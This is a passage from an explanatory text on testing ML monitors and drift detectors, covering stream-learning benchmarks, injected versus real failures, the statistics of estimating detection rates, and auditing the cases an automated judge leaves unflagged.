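The correlation can even be an accident of how someone prepared the data. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) examined a dataset of poker hands. In the original version, predicting that each label will match the previous one is right 43% of the time, as expected for independent labels. In a version distributed with a widely used software package, the same prediction is right 75% of the time.

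Bifet and colleagues suggest measuring accuracy against the rule that repeats the last label:

(accuracy of the classifier − accuracy of the rule) / (1 − accuracy of the rule).

A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that only matches the rule scores 0. On the electricity data, a simple classifier combined with the DDM detector was right 81.2% of the time, which gives a score of about −0.28. The score reveals a weak classifier, but not whether the detector's alarms were correct.

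Testers need to know when each change happened to judge the alarms directly. Komorniczak therefore used artificial streams, with a detector that raised alarms at random. Higher accuracy was associated mainly with fewer missed changes. Komorniczak also reports that accuracy rose with both the false-alarm rate and the average time between false alarms, which is hard to interpret because one is the inverse of the other. In streams from two of the seven programs used to generate them, the changes hardly affected accuracy. Testers can use those streams to check whether a detector ignores harmless changes, but not whether it catches harmful ones.

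### Injected failures and real incidents

Testers can make as many artificial changes as they need and know the date of each, but these changes represent only the failures that someone thought of. For example, a test built from the faults that Wu's automated checks covered would have included none of the personal assistant's 22 silent failures. A monitor's detection rate on injected faults therefore doesn't estimate its detection rate on the next real failure.

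Real incidents are more representative but usually too few to measure anything precisely. If a system has three harmful changes in two years and its monitor detects all of them, the operators can say with 95% confidence only that the monitor detects more than about 37% of such changes.

In their 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues recommend tests that resemble production more closely, with seasonal variation, delayed feedback, interacting faults, and changes caused by retraining the model. They also advise researchers to report how many alarms were correct, how much human work they caused, and whether the response solved the problem. Few sources do this yet. Nine sources evaluated their monitor in live production, and only 24 others reported offline or controlled tests. The evidence is especially thin for generative AI, where 33 of the 50 sources are websites for monitoring tools.

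### Checking a proxy against later outcomes

A proxy that passed its tests can stop working in use, so operators have to keep checking it. Naveed and colleagues recommend sampling both cases the proxy flagged and cases it didn't, then linking them to later evidence such as delayed labels, expert reviews, user feedback or incident reports. Operators can then see how often the proxy is right, which failures it misses and when it needs recalibrating.

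Operators can easily neglect the unflagged cases. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a week and fails in 2% of them, and the judge from the earlier examples flags 160 of the 200 failures. The other 40 are among about 9,350 unflagged cases, so people who check only flagged cases won't find them.

Finding the failures that the judge misses takes many checks. People checking a random sample of 500 unflagged cases would find about two. From that result, the operators would estimate that the judge misses about 37 failures a week, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 134. The judge could therefore be catching anywhere from 54% to 97% of all failures. The operators can narrow this range by combining several weeks of checks, as long as the judge and the system stay the same.

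The review also advises operators to test a threshold on data from a later period than the data used to set it. For example, a threshold based on outcomes from January to March should keep false alarms within the limit in April. If it doesn't, the earlier period was a poor guide to current conditions. Operators would have missed this if they had tested the threshold on random cases from the same three months.

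Intervening in a flagged case can hide what would have happened otherwise, as when a bank blocks a payment. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues could restore the robot and try both options, but operators can't rerun a real case. They can instead leave a small random share of low-risk alarms unanswered and compare those cases with the rest to learn how many of the alarms were correct and how much the response helped.
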